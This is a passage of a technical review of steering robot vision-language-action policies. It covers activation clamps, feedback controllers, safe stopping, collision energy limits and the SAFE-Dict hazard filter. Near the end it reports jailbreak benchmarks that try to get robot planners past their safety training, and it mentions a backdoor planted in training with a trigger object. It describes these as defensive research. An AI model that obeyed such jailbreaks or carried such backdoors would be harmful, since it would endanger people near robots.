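Unsteered arms never reached the height target or the speed target of 30 centimetres per second. As long as an arm stays below its target, the sum of errors can only grow, so the controller would rarely reduce the steering.

The other version is a small network trained by reinforcement learning. Its inputs are the current activations of the ten steered neurons, their change since the last step, the strengths it last applied, and the fraction of the trial that has passed. It outputs a separate strength for each neuron. During training, it received a reward for height or speed at every step and another for completing the task. It doesn't receive the measured height or speed as input, so at run time it responds to the robot's movement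 only as far as the neurons reflect it. The team trained a separate controller for each task, starting from the PID controller's strengths. Without that starting point, success in the speed experiment averaged 71% instead of 76%.

Both controllers kept task success near or above the unsteered level. The table shows averages over the four LIBERO suites, with height and speed given as differences from the unsteered policy.

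| Method | Change in average height | Task success, height | Change in average speed | Task success, speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 71% | – | 71% |
| Static, strength 5 | −0.1 cm | 71% | +0.17 cm/s | 72% |
| Static, strength 10 | −0.3 cm | 71% | −0.10 cm/s | 58% |
| Static, strength 20 | −3.6 cm | 27% | −1.93 cm/s | 2% |
| PID controller | −0.1 cm | 71% | +0.02 cm/s | 73% |
| Reinforcement learning | −0.5 cm | 74% | −0.03 cm/s | 76% |

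The controllers changed the average height by at most half a centimetre, in the wrong direction, and didn't change the average speed. The speed above 20 centimetres per second barely changed either. On LIBERO there was hardly any steering effect to preserve, although Babu and colleagues describe the controllers as preserving the desired steering behavior. A controller that doesn't change how the arm moves won't change its success rate either. The reinforcement-learning version probably succeeded more often because it was rewarded for completing the same tasks that the team later tested.

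The choice of neurons may be one reason the effect is weak. The team searched for neurons matching six words at once: up, down, left, right, forward and backward. The PID controller then applies the same strength to all ten neurons it steers. If the ten include neurons for opposite directions, some of the steering cancels out.

The effect was larger on pick-and-place tasks from BridgeData V2, a collection of robot demonstrations, which the team ran in the SimplerEnv simulator. OpenVLA's average speed rose from 16.9 to 18.9 centimetres per second with the PID controller and to 21.4 with reinforcement learning. Task success also rose, from 40% to 45.8% and 48.9% respectively. Static steering at strength 20 reached 25.2 centimetres per second but cut success to 14.9%. In the height tests, the score for total time above a threshold rose by 21% with the PID controller and 23% with reinforcement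 learning, and success was again higher than without steering.

These are the best results for CTRL-STEER, because the behavior moved in the intended direction and the robot could still do the task. The size of the change is less impressive. If the target was again 30 centimetres per second, reinforcement learning closed about a third of the gap to it and the PID controller about 15%. The extra computation made each step on LIBERO take 8% longer with the PID controller and 12% longer with reinforcement learning.

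### The same clamp on a different policy

Tcheng and Zhu (2026), in *Behavioral Steering of Vision-Language-Action Models in the Low-Parameter Regime*, repeated the clamping experiment on a version of OpenVLA-OFT that outputs action tokens. They clamped 20 neurons matched to "up" and ran all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks 50 times each. They measured carry height, the gripper's average height while it holds an object. The average weights each moment by how far the gripper moves sideways, so lifting an object and holding it still doesn't raise the score.

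At steering strength 10, carry height fell by about 7 millimetres on the two main tasks but rose by about 3 millimetres on a third, putting a bowl on a stove. The success rate on the eight tasks outside the main two dropped from 0.96 to 0.63. At strength 20, it was 0.02, and the robot never completed either main task. Adding the word "high" to the prompt raised carry height by about 2 millimetres without harming performance.

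In the height experiment by Babu and colleagues, steering at strength 10 barely changed success on LIBERO-Goal, which was 77% compared with 77.5% without steering. Tcheng and Zhu clamped twice as many neurons, and their policy had been further trained by reinforcement learning on all 130 LIBERO tasks. Either difference could explain the gap between the two results. Either way, a strength that is safe for one policy and one group of neurons is little guide to what is safe for another, so an operator would have to recalibrate after every change to the model.

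The policy can carry a bowl higher and still put it down in the right place, so a lack of ability doesn't explain why the clamp failed. Tcheng and Zhu showed this by changing the weights instead of the activations. They trained small updates controlled by 8 to 384 numbers, with a reward for carrying objects high in successful runs and a penalty when the success rate fell below 90%. They found the numbers either by evolutionary search, which tries many random variants and moves towards the best, or by reinforcement learning, which works out which actions within a run helped.

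An evolved update with 256 numbers raised carry height by 120 and 135 millimetres on the two training tasks, with 92% success. The policy was therefore capable of carrying objects higher, and the word-matched neurons were a poor way to make it do so. But the same update reduced success on the eight other tasks from 96% to 24%. The reinforcement-learning update of the same size left success on those tasks at 54%, but raised carry height by only 65 millimetres on average.

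The damage depended heavily on the size of the update. When Tcheng and Zhu multiplied the reinforcement-learning update by 0.6, it still raised carry height by 32 millimetres, and success on the other tasks recovered to 0.93. Weight updates therefore trade strength against task success, as activation edits do, but a direction trained for the behavior has a usable middle range. Finding it took several hours on two graphics cards for each update. All these results come from one suite in simulation, with a single training run for each setting.

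### Why one policy tolerates an edit and another doesn't

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compared edits across five VLAs and one policy without language input, in more than 420,000 runs. An earlier version, summarised in an abstract for the machine-learning conference ICLR, covered three policies and more than 25,000 runs. Tcheng and Zhu describe the effects in this work as ranging from catastrophic to negligible, depending on the model and the feature.

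Much of the comparison uses sparse autoencoders to split activations into features. Grant and colleagues removed single features linked to a concept such as "open" or "bowl" and measured the effect on task success. In most layers of the action expert of $\pi_{0.5}$ and the action decoder of GR00T N1.5, removing a feature lowered success by at least 50 percentage points in 40% or more of feature-task pairs. In OpenVLA-OFT, X-VLA and the action expert of SmolVLA, fewer than 10% of pairs showed a drop that large in almost every layer. Removing a feature made no difference in 28% to 92% of cases, depending on the policy.

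The models also differed in how they responded to strengthened features. Grant and colleagues call $\pi_{0.5}$ and GR00T catastrophically sensitive to strengthening, whereas SmolVLA's success rate fell only when they strengthened features fivefold. Network size did not predict how much strengthening a model could tolerate.

The effect of an edit also depends on exactly where it is made, and the team had to correct some of its own results for this reason. In one test, removing a single feature cut success from 90% to zero, but the software had edited the whole residual stream, including information that normally passes a layer unchanged. When the researchers edited only the output of the feed-forward sublayer, removing two to five features had no significant effect. Strengthening features with the corrected edit still reduced success, by 14% at seven times their natural size and by about half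 at fifteen times. Two teams could therefore report opposite results for edits they describe in the same way.

In the study's most forceful edit, Grant and colleagues recorded $\pi_{0.5}$'s activations during one task, then used them to overwrite two layers of its action expert at every step while it was supposed to do a different task. In the ICLR abstract, they had judged such transfers by task success and concluded that they always fail, since none succeeded across more than 528 pairs of tasks.

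The longer study also compared the robot's movements. With copied activations, the arm followed the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 trials and completed its assigned task in 2.6%. The success rate alone did not show that the arm was following the recorded task.

Even this edit did not work equally well on every model. The movements resembled the recorded task more than the assigned one 52.1% of the time on SmolVLA, which is close to chance, and 57.0% on GR00T. GR00T's figure was only 6.7% when the team compared the gripper's velocity instead of the policy's commands.

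In *Steering Robustness into World Action Models via Mechanistic Interpretability and Optimal Control*, Hong, Skifstad and colleagues (2026) offer a test to predict whether a policy built on a video-generating network will respond to steering. These policies predict how the scene will change as well as what the robot should do. The researchers collect activations from normal and disturbed inputs, such as images from a camera that someone has moved. They reduce the activations to three dimensions and check how cleanly a flat boundary separates the two groups.

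The groups separated well in two policies, Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, and poorly in a third, LingBot-VA. Steering then worked on the first two and had only a weak effect on LingBot-VA. This separation test needs recorded data but no steering trial, so an operator could run it before using an edit. Good separation does not guarantee that steering will work, however. In Khayatan and colleagues' work on SmolVLA, speed was easy to separate with a linear classifier but hard to steer with a linear edit.

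Hong and colleagues also suggest that fixed edits can go wrong by overshooting, because they add the same vector no matter how strongly the feature is already present. Their method measures the feature inside the network and adds only what is missing, with a penalty on large edits. On Cosmos-Policy and DiT4DiT, it made the robot more robust to disturbances than no steering or a changed prompt did.

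### A controller that learns its edits

Feedback has worked much better on drones than on robot arms. In *Steering Multirobot Behavior via Closed-Loop Affine Activation Editing*, Das, Chiu and colleagues (2026) steered a policy that flies eight small quadrotors around obstacles to their goals. The policy is a compact network trained by reinforcement learning, with no language model, and they edited a layer with only 30 activations.

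They trained a sparse autoencoder on that layer and picked out the features that correlated best with the behavior of interest. A separate steering network then edits each selected feature $\ell$ at every step:

$$\ell' = m\,\ell + c .$$

The multiplier $m$ ranges from 0.5 to 10 and the offset $c$ from −0.1 to 0.1. The steering network's inputs include information about the target, such as each drone's intended speed or the positions of its teammates. The researchers trained one steering network per behavior in simulation, rewarding the behavior and penalizing crashes. They tested three behaviors: following a set speed profile, flying in square formation, and staying out of view of surveillance cameras that the original policy had never encountered. The table gives each behavior's error and the share of trials without a collision, over 1,000 simulated settings.

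| Behavior | No steering | Offsets only | Multipliers and offsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed profile (error in m/s) | 0.322, 99.0% collision-free | 0.129, 80.6% | 0.085, 98.7% |
| Formation (relative error) | 0.280, 99.5% | 0.096, 76.4% | 0.086, 98.5% |
| Camera avoidance (sightings per trial) | 3,597, 99.1% | 1,261, 45.8% | 1,151, 96.5% |

The speed profile tests most directly whether steering can produce a specified amount of a behavior, because the target speed changes during the flight. The full method cut the error by almost three quarters, and slightly more drones reached their goals safely than without steering. Offsets alone changed the behavior nearly as much in all three cases but caused many more collisions, so an edit that produces the intended behavior can still be a poor choice.

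Das and colleagues adapted two existing steering methods to the same layer to compare them with their new one. Adding one fixed feature direction reduced the speed error only to 0.305. In the formation test, it raised the error to 0.466 and left 22.3% of trials free of collisions. A linear edit modelled on that of Buurmeijer and colleagues reduced the speed error to 0.294 but made the formation slightly worse than no steering. Neither existing method was built for teams of robots, so the formation comparison favours the new method.

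Several differences could explain why feedback worked here but did little for OpenVLA on LIBERO. The drone controller learned by trial which edits change the behavior, while CTRL-STEER starts from neurons chosen for the words they resemble. The drone controller also receives its target as an input and can strengthen or weaken the policy's features individually. The drone policy is also far smaller than OpenVLA, and Das and colleagues have not tried the method on a VLA. When they let the steering network edit all 30 activations directly, without the autoencoder, the formation error rose to 0.797, well above the unsteered level. This suggests that the method may work poorly on models whose layers have thousands of activations, unless the choice of features works equally well there. Das and colleagues also give no formal guarantee of safety or stability.

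### Evidence from physical robots

The results so far from Babu and colleagues and from Tcheng and Zhu come only from simulation, as do all the numbers for the drones. Das and colleagues also flew the formation controller on real Crazyflie quadrotors, without retraining it and with all computation on board. They report these flights only as example paths, in which the drones stayed together where the unsteered policy split up around an obstacle. They didn't test speed control or camera avoidance on hardware.

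Grant and colleagues repeated their copying experiment on a UR10e arm controlled by $\pi_{0.5}$. When the prompt told the arm to put a soft toy in a bowl, activations copied from a block-stacking run made it go for the blocks in all 26 trials. With the two tasks swapped, the arm followed the copied activations over the prompt in 18 of 26 trials. Without an edit, the arm never switched tasks, and a random edit of the same size made it switch once in 48 trials.

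The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres from its position during the recording. The steered arm went to the old position in all 50 trials, while the unsteered arm went to the object. So this edit reliably redirects a real robot, but the robot stops adjusting to where objects are. An operator using this edit to switch a robot to a safer task would need the scene to match the recording closely.

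Gentler edits have also raised task success on real robots. *SteerAct* (2026) reports that editing the part of the policy that encodes its inputs raised mean success across three tasks (handling cloth, moving an object and pushing) from 31.1% without steering to 52.2%. Applying the same method to the action expert raised it to only 33.3%. But DiMaS changed the speed of $\pi_{0.5}$ by editing the action expert, so the best place for an edit seems to depend on the model and the aim.

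*What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026) tested a steering edit that makes a navigation model more likely to reason before it acts. In more than 40 real-world trials, the success rate rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. The robot always started without steering, and an operator switched on the edit only after seeing the robot commit to a wrong choice or get stuck in a loop. If the higher figure includes the trials that needed no help, about 59% of the failing trials succeeded after the edit was switched on. Some of these might also have succeeded on a second attempt without steering. The method depends on someone noticing the failure, and the researchers leave automatic detection to future work.

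## What happens physically when steering or stopping goes wrong?

If a steered chatbot gives a bad answer, the user can ignore it, and the operator can turn off the edit and ask again. If a steered robot makes a bad movement, it has already moved its arm and may have moved an object, such as a mug, by the time anyone turns off the edit. The policy then has to continue from the changed scene. Some results, such as a broken bottle or an injured hand, cannot be undone.

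### How one wrong movement leads to the next

The scene in front of a robot can influence it more than its instructions do. *DeRail* (2026) started OpenVLA-OFT partway through reaching for a bowl and replaced its instruction with "remain still". In all 20 trials, the arm continued to the bowl, closed the gripper and lifted. It still lifted the bowl in 17 of 20 trials with everything except the robot and the bowl masked out of the images. With the images frozen at the views from the usual starting pose, the arm moved but never lifted the bowl.

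For this policy, seeing the gripper near an object was a strong cue to grasp it. An edit that pushes the arm a few centimetres towards the wrong object could start an unwanted grasp, and turning off the edit might not stop it. The policy's learned behaviour can also undo a helpful edit. When Miao and colleagues used COAST to steer robots towards success, the activations in some runs drifted back to the pattern seen in unsteered failures, and those runs failed.

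### Five kinds of physical failure

Most failures count the same in the task success rate, but their physical results differ. The simplest failure is movement in the wrong direction. The clamp meant to raise OpenVLA's gripper lowered it by 3.6 centimetres on average, which is harmless above an empty table but could injure someone whose hand was underneath. An edit can also move the robot in the right direction but too far. In a test by Babu and colleagues, static steering for extra height drove a simulated arm into the top of a microwave.

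A badly disturbed policy may also send commands at or beyond the controller's limits. The controller clips each command to a fixed range, so a command of five times the maximum is reduced to the maximum. This caps the arm's speed, but the arm may still move at that speed in a direction that has little to do with the task.

The last two failures are releasing a held object and freezing at a bad moment. Holding still with the gripper closed is often a good fallback, but a robot that freezes while pouring water keeps pouring, and one that freezes while pressing a hand against a table keeps pressing. A command to stop may also take effect late. In a single test run in *CoEvolve* (2026), two humanoid robots carrying a load received an idle command after the load had moved 19 centimetres, and the load moved another 47 centimetres.

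### Taking over partway through a forbidden task

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely*, measured several of these failures in simulation. They retrained the policies' weights instead of steering activations at run time, so their results are only indirect evidence about steering, but their test would work for either kind of edit.

The team chose eleven LIBERO tasks, such as placing a wine bottle on a rack or turning on a stove, and trained a separate edited policy from OpenVLA-OFT to avoid each one. In some tests, the edited policy controlled the robot from the start. In others, the original policy began the forbidden task and the edited policy took over partway through. The early takeover came ten control steps after the first command to close the gripper, and the later one came halfway between that point and the end of the task.

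They compared seven training methods:

- **Gradient Ascent (GA)** trains the policy away from the demonstrated actions for the forbidden task.
- **GradDiff** does the same but also trains on the permitted tasks.
- **NPO-RT** adapts a method that teaches language models to avoid unwanted answers, and also trains on the permitted tasks.
- **RMU** trains the network so that inputs from the forbidden task produce activations pointing in a random direction. It is the closest of the seven to activation steering.
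- **VLA-Forget** retrains different parts of the network in stages.
- **Refusal FT** teaches the robot to return to its home position.
- **SAFI**, the team's own method, teaches the robot to hold still.

The table gives averages over three LIBERO suites, in percent. A physical incident mainly means that a held object drops more than 10 centimetres without touching the gripper or its goal, or that another object falls that far. A run counts as saturated if at least 5% of its steps include an arm command at or beyond the controller's limits.

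| Method | Forbidden task finished, from the start | Forbidden task finished, after takeover | Physical incidents after takeover | Saturated runs after takeover | Success on permitted tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | 98.1 | 99.7 | 12.1 | 0.0 | 95.9 |
| GA | 1.1 | 12.2 | 16.3 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| GradDiff | 0.0 | 11.7 | 27.5 | 99.4 | 40.4 |
| NPO-RT | 1.5 | 31.9 | 19.9 | 46.9 | 95.9 |
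| RMU | 39.9 | 50.6 | 14.4 | 0.0 | 97.5 |
| VLA-Forget | 0.4 | 30.9 | 20.3 | 53.6 | 72.9 |
| Refusal FT | 0.2 | 11.6 | 4.1 | 0.0 | 87.8 |
| SAFI | 0.0 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 94.6 |

The takeover test matters because it can reveal failures that are rare or absent when a policy runs from the start. When run from the start, NPO-RT almost never finished the forbidden task, and it did the permitted tasks as well as the original policy. After takeover, it finished the forbidden task in almost a third of runs. The contrast was even sharper for Refusal FT, which never turned on the stove when run from the start but did so in 97.5% of early takeovers and every later one.

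RMU finished the forbidden task in about 40% of runs from the start, so most of its 50.6% rate reflects generally weak suppression. The takeover effect is clearer on LIBERO-Goal, where RMU's rate rose from 0.8% to 17.1%.

Failing to finish the task did not make the robot safe. When Refusal FT took over midway through placing the bottle, the robot never put the bottle on the rack, but 65% of runs had an incident. In one run that Liu and colleagues illustrate, NPO-RT also dropped the bottle. GA finished about as few forbidden tasks as Refusal FT, but because it broke the policy, which could no longer do any permitted task. On the Spatial and Object suites, the held object ended up on average 64 centimetres from where it was when GA took over, and the gripper was still touching it in 65% of runs, so in many runs the arm was swinging the object around.

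The incident rates also count some ordinary releases. On LIBERO-Object, every incident with the original policy occurred in a successful run that ended with the object in the basket. Such releases also inflate the rates of edited policies that often finish the task. RMU had incidents in 33.8% of its LIBERO-Object runs, but only 5.7% of its runs had an incident and didn't finish the task. GradDiff had incidents in 29.6% of its runs in that suite, and none of those runs finished the task.

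In another test, an attacker had planted the forbidden behavior during training, with a box on the table as the trigger. GA blocked the behavior completely but had incidents in 40% of runs. RMU and SAFI blocked it with no incidents.

### How the robot learned to hold still

Liu and colleagues built SAFI's training data by replacing every arm movement in demonstrations of the forbidden task with a command to stay put. They left the gripper commands unchanged, so a robot holding a bottle learned to keep its gripper closed. They also trained on the permitted tasks with their original actions. On the Spatial and Object suites, training took about 12 minutes per forbidden task, and held objects ended up an average of 3.1 centimetres from where they were at takeover.

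SAFI worked because its training covered the whole task. When the team trained the holding response only on moments before the gripper closed, the policy still avoided the forbidden task from the start, but after takeover it finished that task in 100% of runs on LIBERO-Spatial and 98.7% on LIBERO-Object. When the team spread the same number of examples over the whole task, the rate was 0.6% in both suites. Activation steering could have a similar gap if researchers build a steering vector only from scenes at the start of a task.

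The learned hold also weakens over time. Doubling the length of the mid-task runs on LIBERO-Spatial from 220 to 440 actions raised the share that finished the forbidden task from 6.9% to 9.4%. All of these failures came from one task, in which the robot held a bowl taken from between a plate and a ramekin. In that task, the gripper was still touching the bowl in 72.5% of runs after 220 actions and in 32.5% after 440.

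With a scripted hold, which commands no movement, the robot kept its grip in every one of those runs and never finished the task. The comparison favours the script because it included only tasks on which scripted holding had worked. Still, on those tasks, software outside the network could maintain the hold at least as well as SAFI, provided something else determined when to start. SAFI's advantage is that the policy itself determines when to start.

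The evidence for SAFI comes from one policy design and one training run per setting. Liu and colleagues note that an unstable object or an interaction already under way may call for a controlled movement, such as putting the object down. Their incident measure excludes contact forces, so a run with no recorded incidents could still involve a hard collision.

### Would activation steering do better?

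No published study appears to have run this takeover test on activation steering. The navigation trials in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* come closest, because an operator switched on the edit after the robot had gone wrong. But they tested whether steering could rescue a permitted task, so they provide little evidence about whether it could stop a forbidden one.

*DeRail* tested a related kind of steering that changes the robot's movements directly. When an instruction changes during a task, the software computes how the policy would move under the new instruction and under those for other tasks that may be pulling it off course. It then pushes the movement further in the direction that separates the new instruction from the others. In simulated tests that switched $\pi_{0.5}$ to a new task partway through another, this raised the success rate from 5.8% to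 54.6%. When the tests began closer to the end of the first task, the rate rose only from 0.8% to 14.2%. The tests measured only whether the robot completed the new task, so they don't show how safely it abandoned the old one.

The same study gives a reason to doubt that editing the backbone would stop a task under way. In $\pi_{0.5}$, the differences between instructions persisted through the backbone but became much weaker in the action expert, so a change to the task represented in the backbone could fade there too. Editing the action expert may work better, since Grant and colleagues made a robot arm follow a different task by overwriting activations there. But their edit also made the arm ignore where objects had moved, which could cause a collision.

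Simply telling the robot to stop doesn't solve the problem either:

- The *DeRail* researchers trained OpenVLA-OFT on 100 short examples of "remain still", then gave that instruction during ten other tasks. The gripper travelled another 41 centimetres on average over the next 100 steps, and in all 50 runs it ended more than 10 centimetres from where it had been.
- *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026) tested six policies with an empty instruction. All six started moving in every trial, and five completed one of the scene's tasks in between 30.5% and 94% of trials.
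- The navigation model in *Green for Go, Red for No* (2026) never planned to stay in place when told to "stop", and kept predicting forward motion.

"Remain still" training failed in *DeRail*, while SAFI succeeded on the same type of policy, possibly because their training examples differed. In the *DeRail* data, the robot always held still with its gripper open, whereas SAFI's examples covered every stage of the forbidden task, including moments when the robot was holding something. The results of training a robot to do nothing can also vary between runs. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, such training prevented contact with objects in all three runs but kept the arm reliably in place in only one.

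### How hard does a robot hit?

The kinetic energy of a moving arm is $E = \frac{1}{2}mv^2$, where $v$ is its speed and $m$ its effective mass, meaning how heavy the arm is in a collision at the point of contact. For a lightweight arm made by Franka Emika, Kirschner, Mansfeld and colleagues (2022), in *ISO/TS 15066*, give an effective mass of 2.9 kilograms. With a rounded value of 3 kilograms, the energies at 0.25 and 1 metre per second are

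$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 3\times 0.25^2 \approx 0.09\ \text{J}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}\times 3\times 1^2 = 1.5\ \text{J}.$$

An edit that made the arm four times as fast would give it sixteen times the kinetic energy. A dropped object can carry even more. A 0.75-kilogram bottle that falls 1 metre delivers $0.75 \times 9.81 \times 1 \approx 7.4$ joules, about five times the arm's energy at the higher speed and nearly 80 times its energy at the lower speed. An edit that stops a slow arm but opens its gripper could therefore increase the danger to someone's foot.

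Safety standards set limits for contact between people and collaborative robots, which share a workspace without a fence. These limits used to be in ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* reports that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 has absorbed it, and IBF Solutions, a machinery-safety company, says limit values now appear in ISO 10218-2:2025. The values below are from the 2016 specification, as listed in *Safe Physical Human-Robot Interaction through Variable Impedance Control based on ISO/TS 15066* (Ghanbarzadeh and Najafi, 2023).

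The specification treats each body part as a spring with stiffness $k$. *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint* (Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi, 2023) converts a force limit $F$ into an energy limit with the formula $E = F^2/2k$. For a hand, with a force limit of 140 newtons and a stiffness of 75,000 newtons per metre, the energy limit is $140^2/150{,}000 \approx 0.13$ joules. The last column of the table gives the speed at which a 3-kilogram arm would carry the permitted energy.

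| Body part | Force limit | Energy limit | Speed of a 3 kg arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 0.03 J | 0.14 m/s |
| Hand and fingers | 140 N | 0.13 J | 0.30 m/s |
| Chest | 140 N | 0.39 J | 0.51 m/s |
| Back and shoulders | 210 N | 0.63 J | 0.65 m/s |

These limits apply when the robot clamps a body part. For brief contact, Kirschner and colleagues use limits twice as high, 280 newtons for the hand and 420 newtons for the back. Doubling the force quadruples the permitted energy, to about 0.52 joules for the hand.

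Much also depends on whether the hand can move away. The specification gives a free hand an effective mass of 0.6 kilograms. In a collision with a 3-kilogram arm, the mass that counts is

$$\mu = \left(\frac{1}{0.6}+\frac{1}{3}\right)^{-1} = 0.5\ \text{kg}.$$

At 1 metre per second, the hand absorbs 0.25 joules, which is within the limit for brief contact. If the hand is against a table, it can't recoil and may absorb the full 1.5 joules, almost three times that limit. At 0.25 metres per second, the trapped hand would absorb 0.09 joules, which is within the stricter limit for clamping.

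A robot can hit a trapped hand with more force than the formula predicts. Kirschner and colleagues drove the Franka arm into a gauge that imitates a trapped hand. At 0.55 metres per second, the formula predicts about 260 newtons for the arm's effective mass, but the gauge recorded up to 413. For the back, the formula usually predicted too much force. Benzi and colleagues call the formula's speed limits "severely conservative", partly because most bodies and robots rebound somewhat and so transfer less energy. The measurements suggest that operators shouldn't rely on the limits being conservative when a robot could trap a hand.

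Contact area also matters, because a force of 140 newtons produces a pressure of 14 newtons per square centimetre when spread over 10 square centimetres, but 140 when concentrated on 1 square centimetre. IBF Solutions explains that the standard therefore limits both pressure, which matters most for sharp edges, and force, which matters most for broad or padded surfaces. A low-force robot may still be dangerous if it is holding a knife, a case that a safety expert raised in Control Design's *Robots allowed contact with humans under new collaborative specification*.

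The limits have other gaps. They come from research on the onset of pain or minor injury, such as swelling or a small bruise, according to DGUV's *Medical/biomechanical requirements*, a page from Germany's accident insurers. They cover contact with the robot system, so they can't be applied directly to the energy of a falling bottle. ISO also restricted the 2016 specification to industrial robots, though it said the principles could be useful elsewhere. The numbers may change because a project to revise the contact thresholds began in June 2025, according to DIN's *Collaborative Safety*.

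The steering studies described so far report positions, speeds and success rates, but not contact forces, so nobody can tell from them whether the robots stayed within these limits. Kirschner and colleagues estimate that measuring three contact points for two body parts takes about five hours, and that a company must repeat the measurements whenever it changes the robot's work area. A steering edit that changes how fast or where the arm moves would arguably call for the same tests.

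## Can steering block unsafe tasks while the robot keeps working?

SAFI, the method that taught a robot to hold still, needs new training for each forbidden task. Editing the policy's activations at run time could avoid this retraining. *SAFE-Dict* (Wen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt so far. It searches the activations for dangerous concepts, such as gasoline or a knife, and weakens them when their combined risk is too high. In simulation, this cut the share of hazardous tasks that OpenVLA completed from 84.7% to 7.8%, while success on harmless tasks fell from 78.6% to 75.8%.

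### Building a dictionary of concepts

The method assumes that a robot can do only a limited range of tasks, so a short list of concepts should cover most of the dangerous ones. To make the list, the team showed a vision-language model pairs of images and instructions from robot data. For each pair, the model named up to ten objects, materials or conditions that matter for the task. For example, "Put the metal mug into the microwave" yields "metal mug" and "microwave".

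A language model then wrote robot-style sentences about each concept and gave the concept a harm weight between 0 and 1. Its prompt included reference values, such as 0.02 for a paper towel, 0.30 for a fork, 0.65 for scissors and 0.85 for a bleach bottle. The weights therefore reflect the model's judgment and are not based on accident data.

Next, the team ran each concept's sentences through the robot policy, together with an image, and saved the activations from the last layer before the policy produces an action. For each concept's direction, they used principal component analysis to find the direction in which these activations varied most. The main version of the dictionary has 128 concepts with 40 sentences each.

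The directions found this way seem to carry the intended meaning. When Wen and colleagues took the ten new examples that most activated each of seven directions, 88% matched the concept, compared with 26% for random directions. The method wouldn't obviously find the concept itself, because principal component analysis usually subtracts the average first, which removes much of what the sentences have in common.

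### From a harm score to an edit

While the robot runs, the software approximates the current activation $h$ as a mix of concept directions. If the columns of the matrix $D$ are the directions $u_i$, it looks for the coefficients $z$ that minimise

$$\lVert h - Dz\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert z\rVert_1 + \lambda_2 \lVert z\rVert_2^2 .$$

The first term is small when the mix reproduces the activation closely. The second pushes most coefficients to zero, so that only a few concepts remain, and the third keeps the solution stable when directions overlap. The software then computes a harm score from the harmful concepts and their weights $w_i$:

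$$s = \sum_i w_i\,|z_i| .$$

If the score exceeds a threshold of 0.85, the software picks the eight harmful concepts that contribute most and shrinks their coefficients by 60%. It leaves the rest of the activation alone, including anything the dictionary can't express. The whole edit is therefore a subtraction,

$$h \leftarrow h - 0.6\sum_{i \in K} z_i\,u_i ,$$

where $K$ is the set of concepts it picked.

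Suppose someone tells a robot to put a gasoline can on a lit stove. In this invented example, gasoline has a weight of 0.9 and a coefficient of 0.8, "lit stove" has a weight of 0.6 and a coefficient of 0.5, and "can" has a weight of zero. The score is

$$0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 1.02,$$

which is above the threshold. The software cuts the two coefficients to 0.32 and 0.20, and the score falls to 0.41. If the stove were absent, the score would be only 0.72 and there would be no edit.

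The example also shows two weaknesses. Shrinking every harmful coefficient by 60% multiplies the score by 0.4, so a score above about 2.1 would still be over the threshold, and the algorithm doesn't check again. The score also measures how strongly dangerous concepts are present, not how dangerous the task is. Moving the gasoline can away from the lit stove involves the same two concepts and could produce the same score. One of the sentences used to build the dictionary is "Move the gasoline can away from the heater for safety."

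OpenVLA's activations may not distinguish forbidden tasks from requested ones. In *Localizing and Editing the Goal Representation of a Vision-Language-Action Model*, Srivastava and Aqlan (2026) trained a classifier to read the robot's goal from its activations. The classifier gave similar answers for an instruction to do a task and an instruction not to do it. The robot also carried out the forbidden task in 79% of 120 runs, about as often as it completed tasks it was told to do.

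### How much did it block?

Wen and colleagues used four sets of tests. Libero-Harm, which they made, rewords LIBERO tasks to include a hazard, as in "put the poisoned white mug on the plate". BadRobot and RoboPair use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. IS-Bench consists of household tasks during which hazards arise.

Only Libero-Harm tests policies that move a robot directly. The other three test vision-language models, such as Qwen2-VL and LLaVA, that plan a robot's actions. Results on these planners, like those on SayCan, are weak evidence about VLAs.

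The table shows attack success rates in percent. On Libero-Harm, the alternative defence is a safety warning added to the prompt. On the jailbreak tests, it is a method the paper calls CCE.

| Test and model | No defence | Alternative | SAFE-Dict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-Harm, OpenVLA | 84.7 | 41.2 | 7.8 |
| Libero-Harm, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 86.3 | 44.5 | 9.1 |
| BadRobot, Llama-3.2-Vision | 73.8 | 63.6 | 6.3 |
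| BadRobot, Qwen2-VL | 29.5 | 7.7 | 5.4 |
| RoboPair, LLaVA | 50.3 | 20.3 | 19.5 |

With SAFE-Dict, $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded on 76.9% of harmless tasks, down from 79.4% without it. The safety warning lowered the success rate of both policies by about ten points or more. On RoboPair, almost one in five attacks still worked against SAFE-Dict, which beat CCE by less than one point.

CCE is probably Concept Enhancement Engineering, which the survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) lists as CEE. That method also steers internal representations towards safe concepts to defend robots against jailbreaks. If CCE is that method, SAFE-Dict isn't the first defence of its kind for embodied systems, although its paper suggests it is. It may still be the first tested on VLAs.

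The results also depend on the settings. About 6% of BadRobot attacks succeeded with the usual $\lambda_1$ of 0.01, 18% with 0.001, and 60% with 0.0001. A higher threshold or a weaker edit spares more harmless behaviour but lets more hazards through. The paper describes no separate set of tasks for choosing these settings, so the headline figures may somewhat overstate how well the method works.

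### An error in the IS-Bench results

*IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) ought to be the best test of whether an agent can stay useful while avoiding hazards. It has 161 household scenarios in which a planner chooses from 18 fixed skills, such as opening something or placing one object on another. To complete a task safely, the planner may have to wipe a dirty plate before putting an apple on it, or turn off the stove after cooking.

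Wen and colleagues report that SAFE-Dict lowered the task success rate from 66.5% to 59.2% and raised the safe success rate from 27.3% to 72.5%. These final rates are inconsistent. The safe success rate counts only the completed tasks in which the planner also met every safety condition that applied, so it can't be higher than the task success rate.

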